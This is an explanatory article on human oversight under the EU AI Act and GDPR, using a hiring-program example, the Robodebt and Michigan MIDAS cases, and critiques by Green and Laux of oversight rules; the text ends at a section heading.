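# Human oversight in risk-based AI regulation

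## What risk-based regulation and human oversight mean

Risk-based regulation sets stricter rules for an activity the more likely it is to cause harm and the worse that harm would be. Under this approach, the maker of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that sorts job applications has heavier legal duties than the maker of one that sorts junk mail. One of the heavier duties is human oversight, in which an organisation assigns people to monitor an AI system and intervene when its use threatens harm. The main example of both ideas is the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, the most strictly regulated class of system that it permits.

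### Risk, and why duties scale with it

Article 3 of the Act defines risk as the probability that harm occurs, combined with the severity of that harm. The current wording appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's mark-up of the amended Act. A music service that keeps suggesting songs its listeners dislike has a high probability of causing trivial harm, while software that reads head scans and misses one bleed in ten thousand has a low probability of causing fatal harm. The definition includes no formula for weighing probability against severity. An engineer might multiply them, but that would require putting a number on harms such as the loss of equal treatment in a job application, and the definition doesn't provide one.

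Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes calculable risk from uncertainty. An insurer can calculate the risk of a house fire from past fires, but the effects of a new technology may be impossible to quantify or still unforeseen. Deciding which AI systems are dangerous is therefore partly a political judgement. Ebers describes a lively debate during the EU AI Act negotiations about which uses to ban and which to classify as high-risk, and he warns that these decisions are hard to make well without empirical evidence and a sound method.

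The legal reason for scaling duties to risk is proportionality. The EU's founding treaty limits Union action to what its objectives require, and a protocol to the treaties requires lawmakers to keep financial and administrative burdens small and proportionate to the aim. Recital 26 of the Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, applies this principle to AI by providing that the type and content of the rules should match the intensity and scope of the risks. Requiring a trained monitor for every spam filter, for example, would be very expensive and prevent very little harm. Canada's federal government, the Council of Europe and the US standards institute NIST have adopted their own versions of risk-based regulation, though Ebers found that they differ considerably over what makes a rule risk-based.

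### The AI Act's classes

The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine practices that the Act prohibits. One is social scoring, which means rating people over time on their behaviour or personality and then treating them badly, either in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did. For example, a city would break this rule if it lowered residents' scores for returning library books late and then moved them back in the queue for housing.

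High-risk systems come next. Providers may sell them and organisations may use them under conditions that include human oversight. A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may have a sensitive use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as sorting CVs for recruitment, with exceptions for systems that pose no significant risk. The Act also adds requirements for certain AI safety components in products already covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, such as the AI in a surgical robot.

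Systems in the next tier down have transparency duties. The provider of an image generator, for example, must mark its output as synthetic. All other systems, from spam filters to most video games, have no specific requirements, though their providers and deployers have a general duty to support their staff's understanding of AI. During the negotiations, the legislators added separate rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models that other companies build into their own products.

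A system's class depends mostly on its intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The same ranking algorithm is high-risk if a company sells it for sorting job applicants and unregulated if the company sells it for sorting warehouse stock. The legislators weighed probability and severity in advance, for whole categories of use. Ebers argues that the law is not truly risk-based because it relies on closed lists, gathers little empirical evidence and never weighs a system's benefits against its risks. He also argues that it regulates too much in some areas and too little in others. The technology trade association CCIA Europe supported his research, so the claim of over-regulation calls for some caution. His point about closed lists is easier to check, since CV-sorting software for a bakery with five employees is in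 the same class as software that screens a million applicants a year. However, a list lets a company look up its duties before it builds anything.

### Provider, deployer and overseer

Suppose a software company develops a program that scores and ranks job applicants from their CVs, and sells it under its own brand. The company is the provider. A supermarket chain buys the program and uses it to fill jobs in its shops. The chain is the deployer, which means the organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority for non-personal purposes. The chain assigns a recruiter as the overseer, who watches the rankings and corrects or stops them when they go wrong.

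One organisation can hold two of these roles. If the chain had commissioned the program from a contractor and put it into service under its own name, it would be both provider and deployer, because the Act's definition of a provider includes anyone who has a system developed, regardless of payment. The applicants have none of the three roles, although the rules exist largely for their sake.

Article 3 defines "provider" and "deployer" but not "overseer". Article 14, which contains the oversight requirement, refers to overseers only as "natural persons", the legal term for human beings. The recruiter's ability to oversee the program depends on the provider, which decides what the program's screen shows and whether it has a stop button, and on the deployer, which decides how much training, time and authority she gets.

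### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Most discussions of oversight sort it by where the person stands in relation to the system. Two common labels, "in the loop" and "on the loop", have a long history in the debate on autonomous weapons, as Baum and Laux note in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026). An independent group of advisers to the Commission listed both, along with "in command", in its guidelines for trustworthy AI, published on 8 April 2019 (Ó Fathaigh, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, 2019). According to the passage reproduced on the web page *Human Agency and Oversight*, a human in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which the group called in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". A human on the loop can intervene while the system is being designed and monitors it in operation.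 A human in command oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decides when and how to use it.

Writers on AI often use these terms loosely. Baum and Laux point out that "human in the loop" can mean a worker who labels training examples, or a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They replace the spatial picture with a causal test of whether the system would still produce a decision if the person did nothing. If it would not, the person is in the loop and works like a gate. If it would, but the person can prevent or change the result, the person is on the loop and works like a switch.

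The hiring program can be set to draft rejection letters and send none until the recruiter approves them, or to send each letter after an hour unless she vetoes it. These arrangements are neighbouring levels on a well-known scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. Yet if the recruiter falls ill, the first arrangement sends no rejection letters, while the second sends one to every low-ranked applicant.

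Baum and Laux also divide work on the loop by when it happens. The recruiter can watch the queue of letters and stop one before it is sent. She can read the logs each month and have the program adjusted, though this is too late for the people already rejected. Or she can set limits beforehand, such as a rule that the program never rejects an applicant whose CV it could not fully read, and revise them as she learns how it behaves. Setting limits in this way is close to what the 2019 group meant by command, although command also includes deciding whether to use the program at all.

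On this account, a required signature does not amount to oversight. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", which is commonly read as requiring a person in the loop. A clerk who approves 400 rankings in a morning without opening a file arguably fits that wording but protects nobody. The AI Act requires that people "effectively" oversee a high-risk system. Baum and Laux take this to require someone who is prepared and positioned to monitor the system and intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. They conclude that a person in the role of overseer is always on the loop.

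That conclusion follows in part from their own definitions, which they say are not interpretations of the Act's terms. They also accept that one person can hold both positions. The recruiter who must approve each ranking may also be the only person available to notice that the rankings have gone wrong. She is then checking a process she is part of, which exposes her to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A recruiter with this bias sees that an applicant is ranked 212th and closes the file unread. Article 14 of the AI Act mentions automation bias by name, and researchers have measured it in many kinds of work.

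### A working definition, and three layers

If a person's position does not determine whether oversight is taking place, a definition has to rest on what the person does and the result. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give such a definition in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, developed from a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. They define human oversight as a deliberate human activity aimed at "sufficiently mitigating risks in the use of an AI system" for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight succeeds if it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, the two quantities that make up risk in Article 3.

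"Deliberate" means that the supermarket chain has to name the recruiter as overseer, train her and give the task a place in its organisation. A colleague who happens to notice an odd ranking is not an overseer. Intervention includes overruling a result, halting the process, flagging a case, passing it to someone senior, and having the system retrained or redesigned. In every case, the overseer needs to understand enough to see that something is wrong and have enough control to act on it.

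Gaube and colleagues describe three ways oversight can be effective, from easiest to hardest. In a handover, the recruiter takes over the files that the program cannot process. In error detection, she finds an applicant whom the program wrongly rejected and puts him back on the list. Synergy requires her to correct the program when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right, well enough that the two together choose better than either would alone. Synergy is the hardest because it also counts the harm that overseers can do, for example by changing sound rankings. It remains open how much risk reduction is sufficient. Baum and Laux, who are also among the framework's twenty co-authors, concede that their own word "substantially" raises the same difficulty.

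A single overseer sees only part of what can go wrong, so the framework divides the work into layers:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. The recruiter stops one unjustified rejection.
- Systemic oversight deals with patterns across many outputs. An analyst compares the invitation rates of men and women over several months and has the program retrained if they drift apart, a fault that no individual file would reveal.
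- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. A compliance officer uses complaints from applicants to require changes to the program.

People in different layers pass information to one another. A recruiter who sees the same mistake ten times can correct ten rankings, but she needs the analyst or the provider to remove the cause. Baum and Laux also recommend layers because someone at a different level can supply the distance that the person at the front lacks when she has to be both gate and switch.

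Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template for documenting oversight and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, documenting who makes which decisions revealed a risk that responsibility would become unclear between two formally appointed overseers, which is useful to learn before a system goes live. The exercise tested the template only on paper and did not measure whether organising oversight this way reduces harm.

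### When the duties apply

As of December 2026, the Act's human oversight requirement does not yet bind anyone. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026 and to Annex I products a year later, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. Article 1(40) sets the new dates at 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products under Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

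| Class | Example | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Social scoring | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for the new ban on AI systems that produce intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | CV-sorting software | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products (Annex I) | AI in a surgical robot | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency duties | Image generator | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking the output of generators already on the market |
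| All other systems | Spam filter | No rules specific to the class |

The legislators explained in recital 40 that the technical standards and guidance on how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise companies. They concluded that keeping the old date would have raised costs without justification.

Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Recital 39 extends this to every copy of the same type and model. A provider that lawfully sells the first copy of a hiring program in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. This exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, but it has no end date for the supermarket chain.

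## Why some risk remains for people to manage

Once the high-risk rules apply, the provider of the hiring program will have to identify how the program could harm applicants and reduce that harm before selling it. Article 9 of the AI Act sets out the procedure, and the European Commission's *Article 9* page gives the amended text. The provider must repeat this procedure throughout the system's life, but does not have to eliminate the risk. Human oversight deals mainly with the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after other safeguards.

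### The risk-management cycle

The provider starts by identifying the known and reasonably foreseeable risks that the system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use it as intended. Suppose its engineers notice that the program marks applicants down for gaps in employment. Parents who took time off to raise children would get lower scores, and most of them are women, so the program threatens the right to equal treatment.

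The engineers then estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, including when recruiters misuse the program in foreseeable ways, such as rejecting everyone ranked below 50th without opening their files. They run the program on 10,000 old applications that experienced recruiters have already assessed. Suppose the program wrongly rejects 6% of the qualified applicants who have a gap and 2% of those who don't.

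Evaluation means deciding whether that is too much. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand, so the provider can't pick a threshold that the finished product happens to meet. If the provider allowed a difference of one percentage point, this program exceeds the limit by three points. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, which matters if the supermarket chain hires sixteen-year-olds.

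The provider then adds controls, tests the program again and judges the risk that remains. This residual risk must be acceptable both for each hazard and for the system as a whole, because faults that are tolerable individually can together make the program unfit for use. After the sale, the provider monitors how the program performs and uses the results to reassess the risks. If complaints reveal that it misreads Polish school certificates, for example, the provider must evaluate that new risk.

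Article 9 sets out how providers must look for risks but does not list any. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits Articles 9 to 15 into 87 separate requirements, which four raters sorted by type. The raters classed all 18 requirements in Article 9 as rules about process. They judged that 8 of the 12 requirements in Article 14, on human oversight, address a risk specific to AI, such as automation bias. The raters were all AI specialists at one institution, and they agreed least about which requirements were specific to AI, so lawyers might count differently. Schnitzer and colleagues also found that the requirements do not explicitly address distribution shift, which occurs when a system receives data unlike its training data. Providers must still deal with distribution shift if it is foreseeable, but they have to identify it themselves.

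The Act doesn't define "acceptable" either. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) is a draft standard, prEN 18228, meant to help providers carry out the procedure. The European standards bodies issued it for comment in May 2026. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but its scope clause specifies no acceptable levels. The provider of the hiring program would therefore have to decide, and defend, how many wrongly rejected parents are too many. Because the standard is still a draft, following it does not yet give a provider any presumption of compliance.

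### Design first, then mitigation, then instructions

Article 9(5) also requires the provider to first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible. The provider must then add mitigation and control measures, where appropriate, for risks that can't be eliminated. Finally, it must give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

For the hiring program, the design control is to stop using employment gaps in the ranking and check that the program isn't inferring them from graduation dates. A mitigation is to hold back any CV the program could not fully read and send it to the recruiter. The instructions would warn that rankings are less reliable for applicants with foreign qualifications, and a training course would show recruiters examples of such mistakes.

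The order makes sense because the later controls depend more on people. Once the engineers have removed the employment-gap rule, it stays removed for every applicant. The warning about foreign qualifications helps only if the recruiter reads it, remembers it and has time to act on it. Most of human oversight belongs with these later controls, including the stop button, which is part of the design but works only when someone presses it.

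Under Article 14(2), as published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, "in particular" where they persist despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. Because "in particular" doesn't limit oversight to those remaining risks, the recruiter should also act on a fault that the provider should have removed by design but didn't.

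The recruiter's task can also extend beyond the risks that the provider had to manage. Article 9(3) covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or adequate technical information, while Article 14(2) contains no such limit. For example, the provider can do little if the chain's managers press recruiters to fill every vacancy by Friday. That pressure may make a risk worse and leave the recruiter as the only safeguard against it.

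The provider can also underestimate the residual risk by expecting too much of the recruiter. Article 9(4) requires the provider to consider the combined effect of all the requirements, including human oversight, so it can count on her to catch some of the program's mistakes. Suppose the program wrongly rejects 200 applicants a year. If the provider assumes that she will catch 90% of these mistakes, it records a residual harm of 20 wrongful rejections. If she catches only 30%, the residual harm is 140. Experiments on overseers give reason to doubt the higher figure. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe the division of responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers as asymmetric. In this example, the provider makes an assumption about the performance of someone the deployer employs.

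### What the person is for

Reducing error is only one reason to involve a person. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) identify nine roles that lawmakers might want a person to play, and point out that lawmakers rarely say which they intend. The table applies these roles to the recruiter and shows whether each would remain if the program became more accurate than she is.

| Role | What the recruiter does | If the program is more accurate |
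|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Reinstates an applicant whom the program wrongly rejected | Survives only if she can tell which results are wrong |
| Resilience | Takes over when the program breaks down | Survives |
| Justificatory | Gives a rejected applicant reasons | Survives |
| Dignitary | Treats the applicant as a person and not a data record | Survives |
| Accountability | Answers for the decision | Survives if she has real control |
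| Stand-in | Shows that the company has done something about the risk | Survives, but may protect nobody |
| Friction | Slows down mass rejections | Survives where speed causes harm |
| Warm body | Keeps a job that the program might have replaced | Survives, for her benefit |
| Interface | Helps applicants deal with the program | Survives |

Unforeseen cases are the most familiar reason for giving people a corrective role. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The estimate is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a doctor who knows the patient can adjust it, even if the software is more accurate than she is on average. She loses this advantage if the provider adds a question about transfusions to the software. Her knowledge also does no good if she overrules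 sound estimates more often than she corrects bad ones.

Conditions can also change after the provider has tested the system. A program may outperform recruiters on last year's applications but do badly once a retail chain has replaced half its cashiers with self-checkout machines and wants different skills. A finding that the program is more accurate than people applies to the conditions of the test, so someone has to notice when those conditions no longer hold, and needs the right information to do so. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, the operators were there to provide resilience, but they couldn't see what had failed because the instruments showed a valve as closed when it was open, and none showed whether water covered the reactor core.

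Accurate predictions do not settle disputes about values. Suppose the program correctly predicts that applicants with young children will leave sooner. Whether the chain may reject them for that reason is still a moral and legal question. Crootof and colleagues use the term "bias correction" for cases like this, where a result may be statistically accurate and still conflict with social values. Such cases justify human judgement somewhere in the process, but not necessarily in every file. If each recruiter applied her own view of parenthood, similar applicants would be treated differently. It would be fairer for the company or the legislature to set one rule publicly.

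The argument from dignity has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, letting a machine make an important decision about someone reduces that person to data, however good the decision is. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky, whom Crootof and colleagues quote, calls this view "neo-Luddite". In the weak form, human involvement matters because a person can listen to the applicant, explain the result and consider an objection. The weak form is easier to defend and to test, since a recruiter who can do none of these things adds little to anyone's dignity. Crootof and colleagues also cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. The origin of the data affected their views much more than who or what made the decision, so adding a person may not address the main complaint.

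Someone also has to answer for the decision. An applicant needs a person to question, and a company shouldn't be able to escape responsibility by blaming a ranking. Crootof and colleagues say it may be legitimate to hold the person in the loop responsible if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Without these she is a "liability sponge", a term they take from M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang for someone who takes the blame for a result she could not affect.

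These reasons call for different powers. The recruiter must be able to change the ranking to correct errors, but to justify a decision she only needs to understand how the program reached it. Crootof and colleagues read the oversight rule in the 2021 draft of the AI Act as aiming both to correct errors and to protect dignity, and found it odd that a product-safety framework should handle harm to dignity. The final Article 14(2) still refers to preventing or minimising risk. Under that wording, an overseer who reduces no risk fails in her main purpose, even if applicants like knowing that she is there.

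### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the government removed people from a process that needed them. The welfare agency compared the income that benefit recipients had reported with the annual income in their tax records. Officers had previously investigated mismatches by hand, asking recipients for evidence and, where necessary, getting pay records from employers. From 2016, an online system sent the letters about mismatches and calculated the debts, and recipients had to prove that they owed nothing. The number of letters rose from about 20,000 a year to roughly 20,000 a week by late 2016.

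Recipients had to report their income every fortnight because that fortnight's benefit depended on it. The tax records gave only totals for a year or another long period, so when a recipient did not supply payslips, the system divided the total evenly across the fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income. Her annual income of A$26,000, averaged over 26 fortnights, was A$1,000 a fortnight. The system therefore treated her as having failed to report A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, and issued a demand that she repay money to which she had been entitled.

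When approving a class action settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, in its *Report* (2023), called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income did not fit the legislation, which required the actual income for each fortnight. Ministers approved the scheme in 2015 based on a proposal that omitted this advice. The Commission also heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts.

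The missing review and the unlawful method caused different harms. An officer who rang the woman's employer would have learned that she had earned nothing for half the year, and would have cancelled the debt. Review would also have caught simple data errors, such as one employer appearing under two names so that the system counted the same wages twice. But an officer who had no payslips and followed instructions to average would have produced the same unlawful debt as the computer. This happened in the scheme's first year, when staff handled cases manually but also used averaging. The Commission found the method itself unlawful, so checking the arithmetic would not have fixed the problem. A lawful calculation using actual fortnightly pay would have prevented most of the false debts, even without a reviewer. The published totals don't show how many of the 433,000 people were affected by each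 cause.

Robodebt's arithmetic was so simple that it might not count as AI under the EU Act. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a comparable system called MIDAS, which accused people of fraud, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them never checked, and then took money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit found 93% of the fully automated accusations to be wrong, along with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so the gap isn't an exact measure of the reviewers' effect. Even so, a 44% error rate is far too high to justify taking someone's wages. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination.

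### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

The Michigan settlement fits an argument in Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them, so the policies give a false sense of security. An agency can then justify adopting a faulty or controversial algorithm by saying that a person will catch its mistakes. When that person misses them, the agency and the vendor can blame her.

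The claim that oversight rules create false security is hard to prove, because it requires knowing what an agency would have done without the rule. Michigan's response to a 93% error rate partly supports the claim. The state promised that a person would review every case, although reviewed accusations had also been wrong almost half the time. Robodebt is evidence against it, because Australia's government adopted a badly flawed system while removing reviewers, and so evidently didn't need the reassurance of an oversight rule. Under the AI Act, a provider can't lawfully skip design controls on the grounds that a person will oversee the system. But when it judges the residual risk, it can still make the error Green describes and overestimate what that person will catch.

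There is better evidence that blame falls on the nearest person. After two Boeing 737 Max crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Boeing at first blamed the pilots. Investigators found a design flaw in the automated flight controls. Crootof and colleagues recount that Boeing had misled the regulator about those controls, which left pilots with inadequate training material. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John McCain* collided with another ship, killing ten sailors. The captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode without knowing that this removed safeguards. The Navy charged him with homicide and later installed a modified version of the system on other destroyers. No oversight law caused either episode, so they show that organisations shift blame onto operators, not that oversight rules make them do it. Still, a rule that names an overseer without giving her real control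 does provide a convenient person to blame.

Green proposes to replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main way of regulating government algorithms. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and provide empirical evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval. For Robodebt, the agency would have had to explain in public why it was averaging annual income when the law required fortnightly income. That might have stopped the scheme before the agency sent any letters. However, officials who kept legal advice out of a proposal to ministers could also have kept it out of a public justification, so the procedure needs reviewers who can demand documents. The Royal Commission's recommendations would partly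 meet this need by opening the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions to independent experts. Green's proposal is harder to apply to a supermarket chain's hiring program, because the chain has no electorate to approve the program.

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts much of the same evidence that human overseers are unreliable but would still keep them. Both the person who takes part in a decision and the person who corrects it afterwards may lack competence or have bad incentives, so there are four problems to solve. For example, a recruiter may not understand the rankings, or her bonus may depend on filling jobs quickly. The analyst who checks the logs may also lack competence or have bad incentives.

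Laux borrows his answer from democratic theory. Democracies limit terms of office, divide power and let courts overturn decisions, on the assumption that anyone in power may fail. Institutionalised distrust applies the same assumption to overseers. The chain could require the recruiter to give written reasons, rotate the task among several people and have a second person decide the hardest cases without seeing the recruiter's answer. Article 14(5) already has a similar rule for remote biometric identification, which requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. There are exceptions for uses such as law enforcement and border control.

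These precautions work better against careless or compromised overseers than against a bad method. Two Robodebt officers working separately from the same instructions would have calculated the same unlawful debt. The method was abandoned only after a 2019 court case in which the government conceded that a debt based on averaged income had no legal basis. Green's review would come before an agency adopts a system, while most of Laux's safeguards operate once it is running, so a government could use both. Both take staff time, and a regulator has to decide which systems are dangerous enough to justify it.

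## Which systems must have human oversight

EU law has two tests for whether a person must be involved, one based on a system's purpose and the other on how far a decision is automated. Under the AI Act, a supermarket chain's program for ranking job applicants needs human oversight because ranking applicants is a high-risk purpose, regardless of how the chain uses the rankings. Article 22 of the GDPR applies if the program rejects an applicant by itself, but not if a recruiter actually makes the decision. Adding a person can therefore take the decision outside Article 22, but the program stays in the AI Act's high-risk class. The GDPR has applied since May 2018, while the AI Act's high-risk rules start in December 2027, so until then only the Article 22 test binds the chain.

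### Two routes into the high-risk class

Article 6 of the AI Act sets out a product route and a list of uses. A system falls under the product route if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a product covered by one of the safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. Second, the product must require a conformity assessment by an independent body before sale. The Annex I laws cover machinery, toys, lifts, medical devices and gas appliances, among other things.

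A safety component either has a safety function or would endanger people or property if it failed. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, issued for consultation on 19 May 2026, illustrate this with household gas appliances. Software that adjusts combustion to save fuel has no safety purpose, but it is a safety component if a fault could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. Software that learns when a family wants the heating on is not a safety component, because a fault would only leave the house cold or raise the bill. Even the combustion software is not high-risk if the appliance needs no independent assessment.

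The other route is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system qualifies only if its specific use is listed. In employment, for example, the list includes allocating tasks according to workers' behaviour or personal traits. This covers software that withholds delivery slots from drivers who respond slowly, but not software that assigns slots only by location and availability.

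The provider's stated purpose determines whether a system has a listed use. A company that sells a general chatbot can't avoid the high-risk class by excluding recruitment in its terms of service if its advertising shows recruiters using the chatbot to rank CVs. The European Commission would also treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its documents present it as suitable for almost anything and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026), a law firm's commentary, calls this "a very significant expansion" of the requirements.

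### The four exceptions and the profiling rule

A system with a use listed in Annex III can still fall outside the high-risk class under Article 6(3) if it meets at least one of four conditions. These exceptions are for software that works in a sensitive area without materially influencing a decision. The examples in the table come from the Commission's draft.

| Condition in Article 6(3) | Inside the exception | Outside the exception |
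|---|---|---|
| (a) Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| (b) Improving the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in finished work | Proposing a substantially different result |
| (c) Detecting patterns in past decisions | Auditing anonymised hiring records for bias | Proposing a new assessment based on past decisions |
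| (d) Preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending how to decide that claim |

The European Commission interprets these conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also treats the list as complete. Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, infers that a provider can't claim an exemption just because its system is harmless. A system that meets one of the conditions needs no separate risk assessment, even if some risk remains. In practice, classification depends on the kind of task the system performs and its influence on the decision, not on an estimate of how much harm it might do.

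A system that meets one of the four exceptions is still high-risk if it profiles people. The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's personal aspects, such as health, reliability or performance at work. Grouping people by age isn't necessarily profiling, but using their age to predict how long they will stay in a job is. One of the Commission's examples is software that looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions. It might qualify under condition (c), but it remains high-risk because it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who hold the interviews, which is profiling.

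Providers decide for themselves whether an exception applies. Before selling the system, the provider must record which condition it relies on and why the system does no profiling, and enter the system in an EU database. After that, neither the provider nor the deployer has the duties that apply to high-risk systems, including human oversight. A market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products on sale, can ask for the record and overturn the classification. It can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

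### A ranking program and a sorting tool

Suppose the supermarket chain buys a second tool to go with its ranking program. The new tool sorts the attachments in each application into folders for CVs, certificates and references, and marks exact duplicates.

Annex III covers the ranking program because it lists the filtering of job applications and the evaluation of candidates, although the program isn't a product under Annex I. None of the exceptions fits. Scoring an applicant is a value judgement, so it isn't a narrow procedural task. No recruiter has assessed the applicants beforehand, so there is no finished work to improve or to compare with past decisions. A ranking also evaluates specific applicants, so it is more than preparation. The program profiles applicants by using their personal data to predict how well they would do the job, so it would be high-risk even if an exception did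 fit.

The sorting tool also handles job applications, and the Commission reads "analyse and filter" broadly, so the tool's provider should assume that it falls under Annex III. However, putting a certificate in the right folder is a narrow procedural task that involves no judgement of the applicant. The Commission's draft exempts a similar tool, which organises information from CVs in a database for recruiters to search. It classes this as a narrow procedural task but cites the paragraph on preparatory tasks, apparently by mistake. The sorting tool would probably qualify for either exemption.

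The sorting tool would lose its exemption if it began to label certificates as useful or less useful, because that is a value judgement. It would also lose the exemption if the provider built it into the ranking program, so that its folders determined which documents counted towards a score. The Commission would then assess the combination as a single system. Otherwise a provider could divide a high-risk program into several modules and claim an exemption for each.

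### Why adding a person does not change the class

Under the draft guidelines, the ranking program is high-risk even if it only advises a recruiter who makes every decision. Classification depends on the program's intended purpose, which is to rank applicants whether or not someone reviews the result. One of the European Commission's examples is a ranking tool whose users "retain discretion to review, override, or supplement" its recommendations. The tool is still high-risk because its scores are a primary input to their decisions.

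An exemption for human review would also be self-defeating. A provider could take its system out of the high-risk class by promising that a recruiter would check the rankings, and the article requiring effective oversight would then no longer apply. The recruiter might have neither the time nor the authority to change a ranking, and the AI Act would give her no right to either.

Human work can still serve as evidence of what the software does. If a manager has already written a promotion review and the software only improves the wording, her original review helps show that condition (b) applies. If the software writes the review and the manager signs it, her signature doesn't help the provider show that the condition applies.

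These guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with final authority. The draft predates the July 2026 amendments to the Act. The Commission missed its original deadline of 2 February 2026 and, as of early December 2026, does not appear to have published a final version. Secure Privacy (2026), a company that sells compliance software, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised to adopt the final text by the end of the year. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), a German law firm's guide, gives no formal timetable. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), another law firm's analysis, mentions a further round of comments before adoption.

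### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Automatic rejection of a job application would normally count, while a film recommendation would not. Levitina's *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* explains that the article operates as a general prohibition, although it is worded as a right. A company can therefore break the rule even if nobody complains.

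The prohibition has three exceptions. A company may automate a decision fully if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide suitable safeguards.

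Under the GDPR, a person can thus take part before the decision is made, which keeps the decision outside the prohibition, or afterwards, when someone challenges it. In both cases the involvement must be meaningful. According to the European data protection authorities' guidelines, which Levitina summarises, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider information besides the machine's output. If a recruiter approves every ranking without opening a file, the decisions are still solely automated.

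### SCHUFA, Uber and Ola

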